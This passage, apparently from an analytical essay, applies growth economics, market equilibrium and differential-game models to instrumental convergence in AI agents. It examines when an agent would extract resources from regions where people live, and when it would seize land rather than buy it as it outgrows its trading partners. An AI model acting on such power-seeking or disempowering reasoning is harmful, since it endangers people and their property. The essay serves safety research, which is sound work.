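| Use of the land | Income | Value at 5 percent | Value at 4 percent |
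|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | $2,000 in the first year, then $200 less each year until it reaches zero | $9,110 | $9,450 |
| Farming | $450 a year forever | $9,000 | $11,250 |
| Forestry | Nothing for two years, then $300, $400, and $500 a year forever | $8,820 | $11,290 |

At 5 percent, the owner should choose the mine whatever they want the money for. An owner who wants a steady income can lend out part of the early proceeds and receive $455.50 a year forever, which is $5.50 more than the farm would pay. An owner who wants to spend everything now can borrow $9,110 against the mine. One who cares only about the total in 30 years can lend all the proceeds and have about $39,400 by then. At 4 percent, all three should plant a forest. The best investment depends on the interest rate, and the owner's wishes affect only what they do with the money.

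Economists call this Fisher's separation theorem. It assumes that owners know the future income from each use, can borrow or lend any amount at the same interest rate, and are each too small to affect that rate. Society as a whole is a closed economy, and Fisher notes that borrowing and lending can't change its income because "there is no one outside to trade with".

Unlike the turnpike theorem, the separation theorem covers impatient agents. An AI agent that wanted to spend as much as possible this week would still have reason to find the most valuable long-term investment available, if it could borrow against that investment.

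### The same capital, different wealth

Economists apply similar reasoning to a small country that can borrow and lend at a fixed world interest rate r. Suppose that k units of capital produce f(k) units of output a year and that a share δ of the capital wears out each year. (This δ is unrelated to the one in Radner's proof.) Borrowing to buy another unit of capital pays off until the extra output only just covers the interest and the wear, so the country should invest until

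f′(k) = r + δ.

This condition doesn't depend on the owner's preferences or wealth. If f(k) = 2√k, and r and δ are both 5 percent, the best stock is 100 units. Ramsey's planner in a closed economy would replace r with its own discount rate. It would aim for 204 units if it discounted the future by 2 percent a year, and 44 if it discounted by 10 percent. With access to world markets, patient and impatient owners should both hold 100 units immediately, even if they start with one unit and have to borrow the other 99.

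The two owners' wealth can still diverge. Suppose both start with 100 units of capital and no debt. Each owner's capital produces 15 units a year after wear, so its future income is worth 300 today. If their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, then after 50 years the patient owner should have total wealth of about 1,340 and the impatient one about 25. Both still operate 100 units of capital, but the impatient owner owes creditors most of the income from its capital.

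Differences in starting wealth can also last forever. An owner whose discount rate equals the interest rate does best to consume the same amount every year, which keeps wealth constant. If an owner who starts with 100 units can consume 15 a year, one who starts with a single unit and borrows the other 99 can consume only about 10, because the other 5 go to interest. The second owner never catches up. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe explain that in the standard model, a country's long-run position depends on its initial net foreign assets, and even temporary shocks have permanent effects. Economists often remove this dependence, for instance by assuming that lenders charge more interest as debt rises.

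So agents with different goals should operate the same capital, but they may own very different shares of it. Ownership probably matters more for arguments about AI and power, since a creditor can usually take the capital of a borrower who doesn't pay.

### What brings back the closed economy

The condition f′(k) = r + δ does not determine k if returns to scale are constant. An agent that can double its stock every period and borrow at 5 percent should borrow an unlimited amount, so something else has to limit its borrowing.

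Suppose lenders will lend an agent in the two-good economy no more than it already owns. For each unit it owns, the agent borrows another, invests both, gets four back, repays 1.05 and keeps 2.95. It grows by a factor of 2.95 per period instead of 2, and its best mix is still equal stocks of the two goods, so it has a turnpike again.

With diminishing returns, a credit limit mostly affects agents that are poor or impatient. In the example with a best stock of 100 units, an agent that starts with one unit and can't borrow would have to consume nothing for more than ten years to reach that stock. If it discounted the future by 10 percent a year, it would do best to stop at 44 units. An agent that discounted by 2 percent would still aim for 100 units, and then lend out whatever else it saved.

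Size also limits what an agent can gain from trade, because large purchases raise prices. Suppose outsiders hold R units of each good and pay less per unit of good 1 as they are offered more of it, so that s units of good 1 buy R·s/(R + s) units of good 2. An agent that sells one percent of R gets 0.99 units of good 2 for each unit of good 1, but one that sells R units gets only half a unit for each. An agent that starts at a thousandth of the outsiders' size and doubles every period will match them after ten periods if they don't grow. From then on, trade adds less and less, and the agent has to produce a balanced mix for itself. Over a long horizon, a fast-growing agent would therefore spend most of its time in a nearly closed economy. This would not happen if the outsiders were optimising agents that grew just as fast.

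Finally, an agent can trade only if it can keep what it buys. AI systems have no legal personality at present, so they can't hold property in their own name, sue a customer who doesn't pay, or offer a lender security. A person or company can do all this on an AI system's behalf, but can also refuse. An agent that trusted nobody to do so would have to rely on things it could control directly, such as the machines it ran on or the keys to a cryptocurrency account. It would have to hold the goods its plans required, except those it could buy with cryptocurrency.

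### Land, energy and ores

Trade lets an agent get scarce inputs from others, but it can't increase the total amount. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) considers an economy in which machines can do all human work but production also needs a fixed factor, such as land. In the main case, land receives a constant share of output. Returns to capital then diminish, so accumulating capital without better technology can raise output only up to a ceiling.

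The ceiling depends heavily on land's share of output. If the two-good economy also needs land, and land's share is s, the stocks level off at 2^(1/s) units of each good. A share of 20 percent gives a ceiling of 32 units, as in the earlier example of diminishing returns, while a share of 5 percent gives about a million. In the 5 percent case, the stocks double ten times in the first fourteen periods, and the growth factor falls from 2 to 1.4 over that time. Planners with different goals should still hold equal stocks of the two goods.

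Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources now receive less than 5 percent of output and that this share is not noticeably rising. In their model, better technology also raises the ceiling on output. With a land share of 5 percent, productivity growth of 1 percent a year would let output grow by about 20 percent a year.

The limit is stricter if capital is a poor substitute for land. Output then approaches a fixed maximum, and nearly all income goes to landowners. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, partly because people use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. But energy use could double only about twelve times before it matched that sunlight. This would take about twelve years if energy use grew as fast as Binder calculates an automated economy would, at roughly one doubling a year.

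An economy limited by sunlight can stay at its maximum because the sunlight keeps coming, but one that runs out of an ore may have to shrink. A deposit that would last 1,000 periods at the present rate of use will last only about ten if use doubles every period. Recycling nine-tenths of the ore after each use would add less than one period of growth, because the economy needs twice as much ore each period as it used in the one before. Once the deposit was empty, the amount of ore in use would shrink by 10 percent per period.

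Substitutes might prevent this decline. Robert Solow showed in 1974 that an economy with a shrinking supply of some resource can keep consumption constant forever by building up capital instead. In the standard version of the model, this works only if capital's share of output is larger than the resource's and capital doesn't wear out. Some apparently scarce ores are plentiful at low concentrations. Trammell and Korinek give the example of rare-earth metals, which should not hold back growth permanently as long as there is enough energy to mine and refine them. Energy therefore seems more likely than any particular metal to be the lasting constraint.

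Fixed inputs also change how an agent's growth affects others. An agent can make more steel without leaving anyone else with less steel, but it can get more land only from whoever has it now or from unclaimed territory.

### Expansion through space

Space contains far more matter and energy than the Earth, but an agent can only reach it gradually. Suppose an agent expands in all directions at speed v, which can't exceed the speed of light, through space that contains an amount n of resources per unit of volume. After t years it can have reached at most

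(4/3)·π·n·v³·t³.

Resources can therefore grow no faster than the cube of time. The growth rate of a cube is 3/t, which falls below 1 percent a year after 300 years. Each doubling takes 26 percent of the time already passed, which is 260 years after the first thousand years and 260,000 years after the first million. However fast an agent's machines can reproduce, their exponential growth must eventually reach this limit and slow down.

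Even growth with the cube of time is a generous assumption, because most of our galaxy's stars lie in a disc roughly a thousand light-years thick. Once an agent had spread through the thickness of the disc, the number of stars it had reached would grow more nearly with the square of time. Over much longer periods, the accelerating expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies permanently out of reach.

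Delay reduces an agent's final stock much less under cubic growth than under exponential growth. With cubic growth, an agent that starts 1,000 years late will have about 0.3 percent less after a million years, provided nobody else claims the space first. An agent that doubles its stock every year loses half its final stock by starting one year late. A very patient agent with no rivals would therefore have little reason to hurry into space, although it would still have reason to go.

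### When the resources belong to someone else

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that can draw on every part of the universe, including the parts where people live. The universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state. In every period, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there, and its action may change the region's state, use up resources or yield new ones. Resources can include technology, so the model can represent an agent that must acquire spacecraft before it can act in distant regions. Like the planner in the turnpike theorem, the agent cares only about the end. It scores each region's final state and chooses the plan with the highest total.

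The main concept in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's paper is a "cheap lunch", a plan for a region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields more. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later produce more. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in some region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that the rest of its plan leaves unused. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that at least one best plan will then extract resources from that region. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere, *every* best plan will extract them. This also holds if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose from changes in the region.

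They illustrate this with a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits that are 0, 1 or permanently disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which disorders it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, but may give more weight to some regions than to others. Suppose people live in a region with the bits 1, 0, 1, and the only other region has three 0s and a weight of 1. The agent's best plan depends on the weight it gives to the people's region:

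| Weight on the people's region | What the agent does there | Final state of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | Burns all three bits to set the three elsewhere to 1 | All disordered |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Burns only the 0 | 1, disordered, 1 |
| More than 1 | Sets the 0 to 1 with energy from elsewhere | 1, 1, 1 |

The agent changes the people's region at every weight, except for ties at the boundaries. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, whatever its values are, the agent in this model doesn't leave the region alone. But this holds only for agents that want 1s. Their general model also allows an agent to score the arrangement 1, 0, 1 high enough that it would leave the region as it was.

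Resources in the Bit Universe can also only be used up. Burning a bit yields exactly enough energy to flip another, so resources cannot grow and the agent has no reason to take them early. The example therefore supports the claim that an agent would take resources from others, but not the claim that it would accumulate them first.

### Reasons to leave a region alone

The argument for extraction fails if extraction uses more resources than it yields, if the agent has no further use for resources, or if the agent cares more about keeping the region as it is than about what it could gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find the first of these implausible for the Earth. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre also holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. They add that the much larger amounts of energy in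 space don't give an agent a reason to leave the Earth's alone, because it could take both.

That reply seems right for an agent with resources to spare, but a growing agent may not have any. The cheap-lunch theorems require a cheap lunch to use only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle. An agent on the turnpike reinvests everything, so an extraction project has to compete with its other investments. If the agent can double its stock every year, it should ignore a region where each unit invested returns only 1.5 units a year later, and people there would be safe because the agent's other investments return more.

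This protection would last only as long as the better investments did. Fixed inputs and limits on travel eventually lower growth rates, and then even a region with a small return becomes worth using. An agent with no concern for people might therefore leave them alone during its fastest growth and take their resources later.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the model's theorems about indifferent agents are plausible but unsurprising, since agents readily use up things whose welfare they don't care about, as people do with coffee beans. The theorem about agents that do care shows only that they would sometimes move resources between places, as governments often should. Supporting Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would require showing that almost any highly capable agent would probably face, and prefer, an option that permanently disempowered people, and Thorstad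 finds no argument for that.

Thorstad also points out that the agent's weights have to come from somewhere. Designers would presumably give a large weight to the region where people live, in which case resources would flow into it. They could also multiply the value of each action by the probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic, or have the agent ignore actions for which that probability was too low. Philosophers have proposed many other ways to rule out terrible trade-offs, such as moral constraints, risk aversion and limits on how much utility any outcome can have, and an agent clever enough to disempower humanity should be able to understand them.

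Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already answered part of this. In the Bit Universe, a large weight protects the people's region from being burned but not from being rearranged. They argue that human preferences are complicated and that an agent with different preferences is unlikely to satisfy them by accident, however much it cares about the region. They also accept that choosing the right goals, or building agents that don't maximise anything, could avoid the problem. Thorstad replies, correctly, that their theorems don't support the claim about human preferences. The theorems show what an agent with given values would do to a region, but the disagreement is mostly about which values AI agents will have.

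### Buying or taking

In the model, buying resources and seizing them are both just ways to get resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore predict that an agent would trade with people only while trade brought it more than force would. Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall had argued earlier that capable AI systems would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this is reasonable only if the AI system isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

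Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to an agent and its owner asks for 60, so buying it gains the agent 40. An attempt to seize the land would succeed nine times in ten but destroy a fifth of its value, so the attempt is worth 72 on average, before subtracting the losses from the fight and from the end of trade with the owner. Seizing the land is better than buying it only if those losses total less than 32. If the agent expects to gain 2 a year from trading with the owner and discounts the future by 5 percent a year, the lost trade alone is worth 40, so the agent should buy the land.

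An agent that was sure to succeed without doing any damage would gain by seizing the land unless its other costs came to more than 60, the full price of the land. A higher price therefore makes force more attractive, and as the economy grows, prices should rise most for scarce inputs that nobody can produce. An agent that outgrows everybody else also gains less from trading with them, relative to its size. Trade therefore protects owners best early on, when the agent is small and land is cheap. This calculation could change a great deal depending on how hard the owners would fight back and whether they would strike first.

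Property rights for AI systems might reduce the risk of conflict with humans. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that, under present law, humans and AI systems with different goals could both have reason to attack first, because neither can rely on a peaceful bargain. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, both sides could gain from a long series of small trades and would lose those gains by fighting. This argument seems most convincing for agents about as powerful as humans. But the same rights would also remove some obstacles to borrowing and investing, which would help an agent grow beyond that level of power.

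Even peaceful buying can leave people worse off. If an agent outbids tenants for the land they rent, the landowner gains and the tenants lose. Trammell and Korinek find something similar for whole economies with a fixed supply of land. Once machines can do all human work, wages stagnate in the long run if new technology raises the productivity of people and machines equally. Wages fall if machines are perfect substitutes for people and new technology improves only the machines. In both cases, landowners receive a constant share of a growing output. People who owned land or shares could therefore gain a lot from an agent's growth, but people with only their labour to sell might not.

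### The four tests in an open economy

Access to markets strengthens goal independence more than any other change to the model so far. Agents should run the same productive capital even if they differ in both patience and final goals. Credit limits weaken this result for impatient agents, but an agent that cares only about a distant date isn't impatient. However, technology alone no longer predicts what an agent will hold, because the most profitable mix depends on prices. The best guess at a resource that almost any agent would want is money for a small agent and land or energy for a very large one.

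Start independence may hold for the capital agents operate but not for the wealth they own. With good credit, a poor agent can immediately operate as much capital as a rich one, but the difference in their wealth may be permanent. In space, a late start would hardly matter in the long run if there were no competition, but if agents could claim territory and keep it, a late starter might find none left.

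Borrowing weakens accumulation first, because an agent that values present spending can spend its future income now. It may run a large business and still get steadily poorer. An agent that cares only about its final stocks has no reason to do this and should keep reinvesting or lending. Its growth should still slow once it depends on land, sunlight or the speed of its spacecraft.

The results are most worrying on the last test, cost to others. Trade by itself makes an agent less dangerous, since the people it buys from must be willing to sell. But a growing agent must eventually get more of the fixed inputs from other people, and nothing in the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares makes it buy them if taking them uses fewer resources. The risk seems greatest from an agent that has become much stronger than its neighbours, doesn't care what happens to them, and has run out of faster ways to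 grow.

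## Many owners with different goals in a competitive market

An agent in an open economy faces prices set by outsiders whose plans aren't in the model. If everybody plans over a long horizon, their choices together determine the prices, and nobody controls the combined result. The standard competitive model also assumes that each owner is too small to affect prices and doesn't try to influence what the others do.

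Owners who care only about their final stocks do almost the same thing in a market as a single planner would. In the two-good economy, suppose one owner has 90 percent of the starting stock and wants only good 1 at the end, while the other has 10 percent and wants only good 2. If the goods trade one for one, both owners do best to follow the planner's path, with nine balanced periods and a switch in the tenth. Starting from one unit of each good between them, they end with 1,843 units of good 1 and 205 units of good 2, the same amounts each would have reached alone.

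Owners who consume something every year, as Ramsey's planner does, are harder to analyse. The main competitive turnpike theorems concern such owners.

### How prices can stand in for a planner

Radner's proof requires a single standard for ranking paths, but each owner in a market has its own standard. In 1960, the economist Takashi Negishi showed how to construct a common one.

Suppose an owner can buy consumption for any future date. It does best to buy more for date t until

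β^t·u′(c_t) = λ·p_t.

Here β is the owner's discount factor, u′(c_t) is the satisfaction it would get from one more unit at date t, p_t is today's price for that unit, and λ is the satisfaction it would get from one more unit of wealth. Owners have different values of λ but face the same prices, so if a planner multiplies each owner's satisfaction by 1/λ, an extra unit at any date is worth the same whoever receives it. This equality is the condition for maximizing the sum of all owners' satisfaction, weighted by 1/λ.

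The competitive economy follows the path this planner would choose, so turnpike theorems about planners apply to it. An extra unit of wealth brings less satisfaction to a rich owner than to an otherwise identical poor one, so the rich owner has a larger weight. If owners are equally patient and their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, the weights are proportional to wealth.

Negishi's argument requires convex technology. With increasing returns, a firm that took prices as given might want to expand without limit, and then no competitive equilibrium would exist.

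Nobody has the weighted sum as a goal, and every owner may dislike the planner's priorities. The weights depend on how wealthy each owner is, which depends on prices, so an economist has to work out the equilibrium before calculating them. If different owners had started out rich, the economy would follow a different planner's path.

### How long starting wealth matters

*An Integration of Equilibrium Theory and Turnpike Theory* (Bewley, 1982) uses this device to prove a turnpike theorem for markets. The model has a finite number of firms and households, and the households live forever and have the same discount factor. If this factor is close enough to 1, the economy converges to a stationary equilibrium, where prices, production and each household's consumption stop changing. Initial holdings affect the weights, and therefore which of the many stationary equilibria the economy approaches.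 Some households may remain creditors forever and others debtors.

Suppose K units of capital and a fixed amount of labour produce 2√K units of output each year, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. Half of the output pays for the use of capital, and the other half pays wages. Two owners each do half the work. The rich owner starts with 25 units of capital and the poor owner with none. Each owner's satisfaction is proportional to the square root of their consumption. The table shows where they end up for three discount rates.

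| Discount rate per year | Total capital | Rich owner's capital | Poor owner's capital | Rich owner's yearly consumption | Poor owner's yearly consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 1% | 278 | 185 | 93 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 0.1% | 384 | 242 | 143 | 10.05 | 9.95 |

The total depends only on the technology and the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5 percent, it approaches 100 units however the owners divide the initial 25. But if each had started with 12.5 units, each would end with 50, and if the poor owner had started with everything, their final positions would be reversed.

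With several products, starting wealth also affects what kinds of capital the economy builds. Suppose the rich owner wants only paperclips and the poor owner wants only statues. The two products are equally hard to make, and each requires its own type of machine. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the economy ends up with three paperclip machines for every two statue machines. Swapping the owners' starting wealth reverses this ratio. Since the owners consume every year, their goals shape the stock of machines throughout the horizon, not only near the end.

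Makoto Yano proved in 1984 that the long-run equilibrium's dependence on initial capital fades as the discount factor approaches 1. For any given initial distribution of capital, the long-run equilibrium gets arbitrarily close to an equilibrium without discounting. Extremely patient households accumulate capital until more of it would hardly raise sustainable consumption. Capital then earns its owners almost no interest, so how much a household can consume depends instead on the skills and natural resources it has in every period, and inequality in those still matters.

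In the table, the gap in consumption shrinks from 50 percent to about 1 percent, while the gap in holdings widens from 60 units to about 99. Yano's result is therefore reassuring about living standards, but it doesn't imply that initial advantages in ownership disappear. If owning machines brings control over what they do, the gap in holdings could matter even when the machines earn nothing.

### When some owners are more patient

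Ramsey guessed in 1928 that if people differed in patience, society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Robert Becker confirmed this in 1980 for an economy in a steady state where nobody can borrow. The most patient household owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that the economy does reach that state if households can adjust their saving continuously. After some finite date, only the most patient household owns any capital, whoever owned it at the start. If households instead decide once per period, there are counterexamples in which total capital cycles forever or an impatient household never permanently stops owning capital.

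Suppose the two owners in the example start with 50 units of capital each, and one discounts the future by 2 percent a year and the other by 10 percent. Total capital rises from 100 to 204 units, and the impatient owner's share falls to zero. That owner ends up consuming only its wages, about 7.1 units a year. If it could borrow against its future wages, it would eventually lose most of those too. In Bewley's model, which allows such borrowing, all households except the most patient consume nothing after some date.

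This concentration of ownership depends on each household having a fixed discount rate. *Optimal growth with many consumers* (Lucas and Stokey, 1984) instead assumes that households become less patient as they consume more, but it proves convergence only for two households in an economy without production. *A Simple Dynamic General Equilibrium Model* (Epstein, 1987) extends the result to any number of households in an economy that produces one good. Each household's holdings converge to a level that doesn't depend on initial ownership, and more patient households hold more.

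Suppose the patient owner's discount rate is 0.5 percent plus half a percentage point for each unit it consumes a year, and the impatient owner's is 2 percent plus the same increase per unit. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the patient owner stops saving once it consumes 9 units a year, and the impatient one once it consumes 6. They then hold 80 and 20 units of capital. Epstein's theorem covers only starting points fairly close to this outcome, so it doesn't guarantee that an owner who starts with nothing will get there.

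Epstein defends the assumption partly because stability requires it. Convergence fails if two or more households become *more* patient as they get richer. Epstein also says that nobody has established whether the assumption is true of people. The assumption seems even less safe for AI agents, because an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible on a distant date has no reason to become impatient when it gets rich. Becker's result is therefore probably the better guide to a market that contains such agents.

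### Total capital and individual holdings

In the example with unequal patience, total capital doubles while one of the two owners sells everything it has. Someone who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that both owners were seeking resources.

The mistake can be much larger. Suppose a hundred agents start with equal wealth in the two-good economy. One reinvests everything, and the other 99 spend a tenth of their wealth on their goals each period. Total wealth grows by 80 percent in the first period, and its growth factor then rises toward 2. After 44 periods, the agent that reinvests everything owns more than half of all wealth.

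Economists often model a whole population as a single "representative consumer". *A representative consumer theory of distribution* (Caselli and Ventura, 2000) points out that ownership can still shift in many different ways within an economy that behaves like one consumer. Total capital may not follow a single consumer's path either. In Epstein's model, its path depends on who owns the capital unless all households adjust their consumption at the same speed.

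Instrumental convergence is a claim about individual agents, so theorems about total capital do not support it directly. They do support the claim that wealth tends to move to the agents most inclined to accumulate it, which is closer to natural selection than to a reason for action that all agents share. Thorstad's objection to Goal Pursuit, that most agents might have moderate goals, would then be less reassuring than it seems, because a small minority of very patient agents could end up owning most of the capital.

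Such a minority would need a lot of time, though, and would need the others to keep respecting its property as its share grew. People could decide to tax its wealth or shut it down long before 44 periods had passed.

### Can a group act as one planner?

Owners might also pool their stocks and plan together. If they are equally patient, this works even when they want different things. They can add up their goals with fixed weights and maximise the total, with one part of the pool making paperclips and another making statues. The total has the same discount factor as each owner's goal, so the group has no reason to change its plan later.

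Differences in patience are harder to combine. In *Collective dynamic choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2015) proved that if a group's members have different discount factors, any method of combining their preferences must violate unanimous preferences, simply follow one member, or be time-inconsistent. They also proved that voting can go in circles, with the group choosing one plan over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

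The working paper Jackson and Yariv (2011) gives a simple example of time inconsistency. Constantine and Patience have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, and they choose the option with the larger sum of their discounted satisfaction. Offered 10 units of satisfaction each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and take the 10. Offered 10 each tomorrow or 15 each the day after, they compare 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 with 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 and prefer the 15. But the next day they face the original choice again and take the 10.

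Their joint discount factor is 0.65 between today and tomorrow but nearly 0.8 between the tenth day and the eleventh, because Constantine hardly cares about the tenth day or the eleventh. Such a group always plans to be patient later, and if it reconsiders every day, it may never become patient. Jackson and Yariv also asked experimental subjects to choose on behalf of people with different discount factors. Three-quarters of the subjects showed this bias toward the present, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent.

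Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that the theorem tacitly assumes that the group weighs its members in the same way on every date. The group can be consistent if it instead multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period. Patience and Constantine begin with equal weights, but Patience has 62 percent of the total weight after one day and 99 percent after ten. The group sticks to its plan, which increasingly resembles the one Patience would have made alone.

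This objection is correct, and it also explains what happens in a market. When owners can borrow freely, the weights in Negishi's sum apply to satisfaction as seen from the first day, so the influence of impatient owners shrinks at exactly the rate that Millner and Heal require. Impatient owners trade later consumption for more now, and enforceable contracts hold them to that trade. A group without such contracts would need another way to hold its impatient members to the plan.

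Many AI systems might consist of several agents with different instructions. A company could tell one agent to finish a job by the afternoon and another to keep a service running for years. These agents differ in patience as well as in goals, so a team that used fixed weights would have the same problem as Constantine and Patience. Copies of one agent with the same goal and horizon would avoid this problem. A team whose agents bought computing time from each other under binding contracts would also avoid it, but its behaviour would come to reflect its most patient members. A safety assessment based only on the average member could therefore miss what the team would do over a long horizon.

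The theorems assume that every member of such a team knows its goal and never makes mistakes, so they don't show how coherent these teams are in practice. Real agents may misread instructions or lose track of a goal, which would make a team less coherent. But similar training could make their goals and horizons more alike.

### The four tests with many owners

Goal independence still holds for owners who care only about final stocks. They hold the same mix of goods until near the end, and trade makes this easier. If owners consume along the way, their goals affect which kinds of machines the economy builds, and each owner's influence is proportional to what that owner can spend. In the one-good example, the *amount* of capital depends on how patient the owners are but not on what they want from the capital.

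If all owners are equally patient, their total capital in the long run doesn't depend on their initial holdings, but how it is divided among them does. An early lead can last forever, although it matters less and less for consumption if everyone is very patient. If discount rates are fixed and unequal, each owner's long-run holdings can also be independent of initial holdings, but only because all but one of the owners end up with nothing.

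Owners with distant goals reinvest for most of the horizon, while impatient owners run down what they have, even when the economy is growing. The test result for an economy as a whole is therefore weak evidence about any single agent in it.

Nobody takes anything by force in a competitive market, but whether one owner's saving harms others depends partly on whether machines need workers. In the example with unequal patience they do, so the patient owner's saving raises the impatient owner's wages from 5 units a year to 7.1. If machines could do all the work, the impatient owner might have no wages to fall back on after selling its capital, even though it had agreed to every sale.

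## Rivals who commit to investment plans in advance

Unlike an owner in a competitive market, an agent with a few large rivals has to consider what each of them does. If two firms supply a whole market and one builds more capacity, the price falls and the other earns less from its existing capacity.

In the simplest case, all the rivals fix their investment plans at the start. Under fairly general conditions, their stocks then stay near a single turnpike for most of a long horizon, wherever the stocks start and whatever the rivals want at the end. But where this turnpike lies depends on what every rival wants along the way.

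### Differential games and open-loop plans

A differential game is a game in which several agents control stocks that change continuously over time, and each agent's payoff depends partly on stocks that others control. Fershtman and Muller (1984), in *Capital Accumulation Games of Infinite Duration*, analysed such a game between two firms. Firm i has capital K_i, invests at the rate I_i, and loses a share δ of its capital to wear each year, so that

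dK_i/dt = I_i − δK_i.

It chooses its investment to maximise total discounted profit,

∫ e^(−rt)·[π_i(K_1, K_2) − C_i(I_i)] dt,

where r is the discount rate. The profit π_i rises with the firm's own capital and falls with its rival's. The cost C_i rises faster the more the firm invests at once, so it pays to build gradually. The capital could be machines that the firms rent out at a price that depends on the total stock. It could also be goodwill, which a firm builds by advertising and loses as customers forget.

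In an open-loop equilibrium, each firm fixes at the start how much it will invest on every future date, and each firm's plan is the best reply to the others' plans. If all the firms keep to their plans, none will later wish it had chosen differently. But if one firm departed from its plan, the others would still follow theirs. This is true even in games with random shocks, such as the one Cohen and Zitridis (2026) analysed in *Turnpike Estimates and Limiting Behavior for N-Player Differential Games under Displacement Monotonicity*. There, an agent's plan can depend on the shocks to every agent, but not on another agent's change of plan.

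Assuming that rivals commit to their investment plans in advance is a strong assumption. The mathematician Bressan considers such "open-loop" plans natural when agents know only the initial state of the game. When agents can observe current stocks, he considers strategies that respond to those stocks more appropriate. A firm that has ordered a power plant is committed to it for a few years, but not to everything it will build over the next fifty. The assumption makes no difference if there are so many agents that none of them can affect the rest.

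### One pair of stocks to converge on

Suppose both firms' stocks have stopped changing, so that each firm invests just enough to replace what wears out. Fershtman and Muller show that neither firm wants to change its stock if

(r + δ)·C_i′(δK_i) = ∂π_i/∂K_i.

On the left is the yearly cost of holding one more unit of capital, which consists of interest and wear on what that unit cost to build. On the right is the extra yearly profit that the unit brings. There is only one pair of stocks at which this holds for both firms if the firms' own capital affects their marginal profits more than their rival's capital does. (In symbols, the product of the two own effects must be larger than the product of the two cross effects.)

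From given starting stocks, only one pair of initial investment rates leads to the two firms' steady capital levels, and others lead away from them. Fershtman and Muller proved that such a pair of rates exists for any starting stocks. If one firm's capital settles at its steady level, the other firm's best reply is a plan that makes its own capital settle too. They could therefore look for an equilibrium among plans that make capital settle, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is one.

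As Fershtman and Muller point out, this proof does not rule out other equilibria that never settle. Their 1986 paper, *Turnpike properties of capital accumulation games*, gives conditions under which *every* equilibrium of the endless game converges to the same pair of stocks. They also proved a turnpike theorem for games with a final date. In these games, the firms' stocks stay close to that pair except during an initial period, when the firms build up capital, and a final one, when the approaching end changes what is worth building.

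As with Ramsey's planner, the turnpike here is a level of capital, not a direction of growth.

### Two rivals in numbers

Suppose that firm i's yearly profit before investment is K_i(a − K_i − bK_j) and that investing at the rate I costs cI²/2 a year. Here b measures how much a unit of the rival's capital lowers the price that the firm gets. The steady-state condition becomes

(r + δ)·cδK = a − 2K − bK,

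so each firm holds

K = a/(2 + b + cδ(r + δ)).

If the two firms instead maximised their joint profit, each would also count the loss of bK that an extra unit of its capital causes the other firm, and the 2 + b in the formula would become 2 + 2b. A firm with no rival would hold a/(2 + cδ(r + δ)).

The table below shows the results for a = 10, b = 1, c = 10, and δ = r = 0.1. The last row shows the results of the same reasoning for ten firms.

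| | Stock per firm | Total stock | Price | Yearly profit per firm, after investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm with no rival | 4.55 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 23.8 |
| Two firms maximising joint profit | 2.38 | 4.76 | 5.24 | 12.2 |
| Two rivals | 3.13 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 11.2 |
| Ten rivals | 0.89 | 8.93 | 1.07 | 0.9 |

A firm with one rival holds less capital than it would alone, but the two together hold more than a single firm would. Each holds 31 percent more than it would if they cooperated, and both are worse off as a result. Ten rivals together earn 9.2 a year, well under half of what one firm would earn alone.

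Fershtman and Muller assume that more capital always raises a firm's profit, but in this example that stops being true at large stocks. One can still solve the example directly because all its equations are linear. Suppose the game lasts 40 years. Firm 1 starts with four units of capital and firm 2 with none. At the end, firm 1 receives 10 for each unit it still holds and firm 2 receives nothing.

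| Year | Firm 1's capital | Firm 2's capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 3.49 | 2.59 |
| 10 | 3.22 | 3.02 |
| 20 | 3.13 | 3.12 |
| 30 | 3.14 | 3.11 |
| 35 | 3.27 | 3.00 |
| 38 | 3.65 | 2.75 |
| 40 | 4.39 | 2.39 |

The head start shrinks by 26 percent a year, and the effect of the firms' different final goals shrinks by about 33 percent for each year further from the end. In year 20, an observer could hardly tell which firm had started with everything or which one wanted capital at the end.

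### Strict diagonal concavity

The turnpike theorems for a single planner need convexity, or its equivalent for payoffs, concavity. If one agent has a smooth, strictly concave payoff u and x and y are two different lists of stocks, then

Σ (x_i − y_i)·[∂u/∂x_i(x) − ∂u/∂x_i(y)] < 0.

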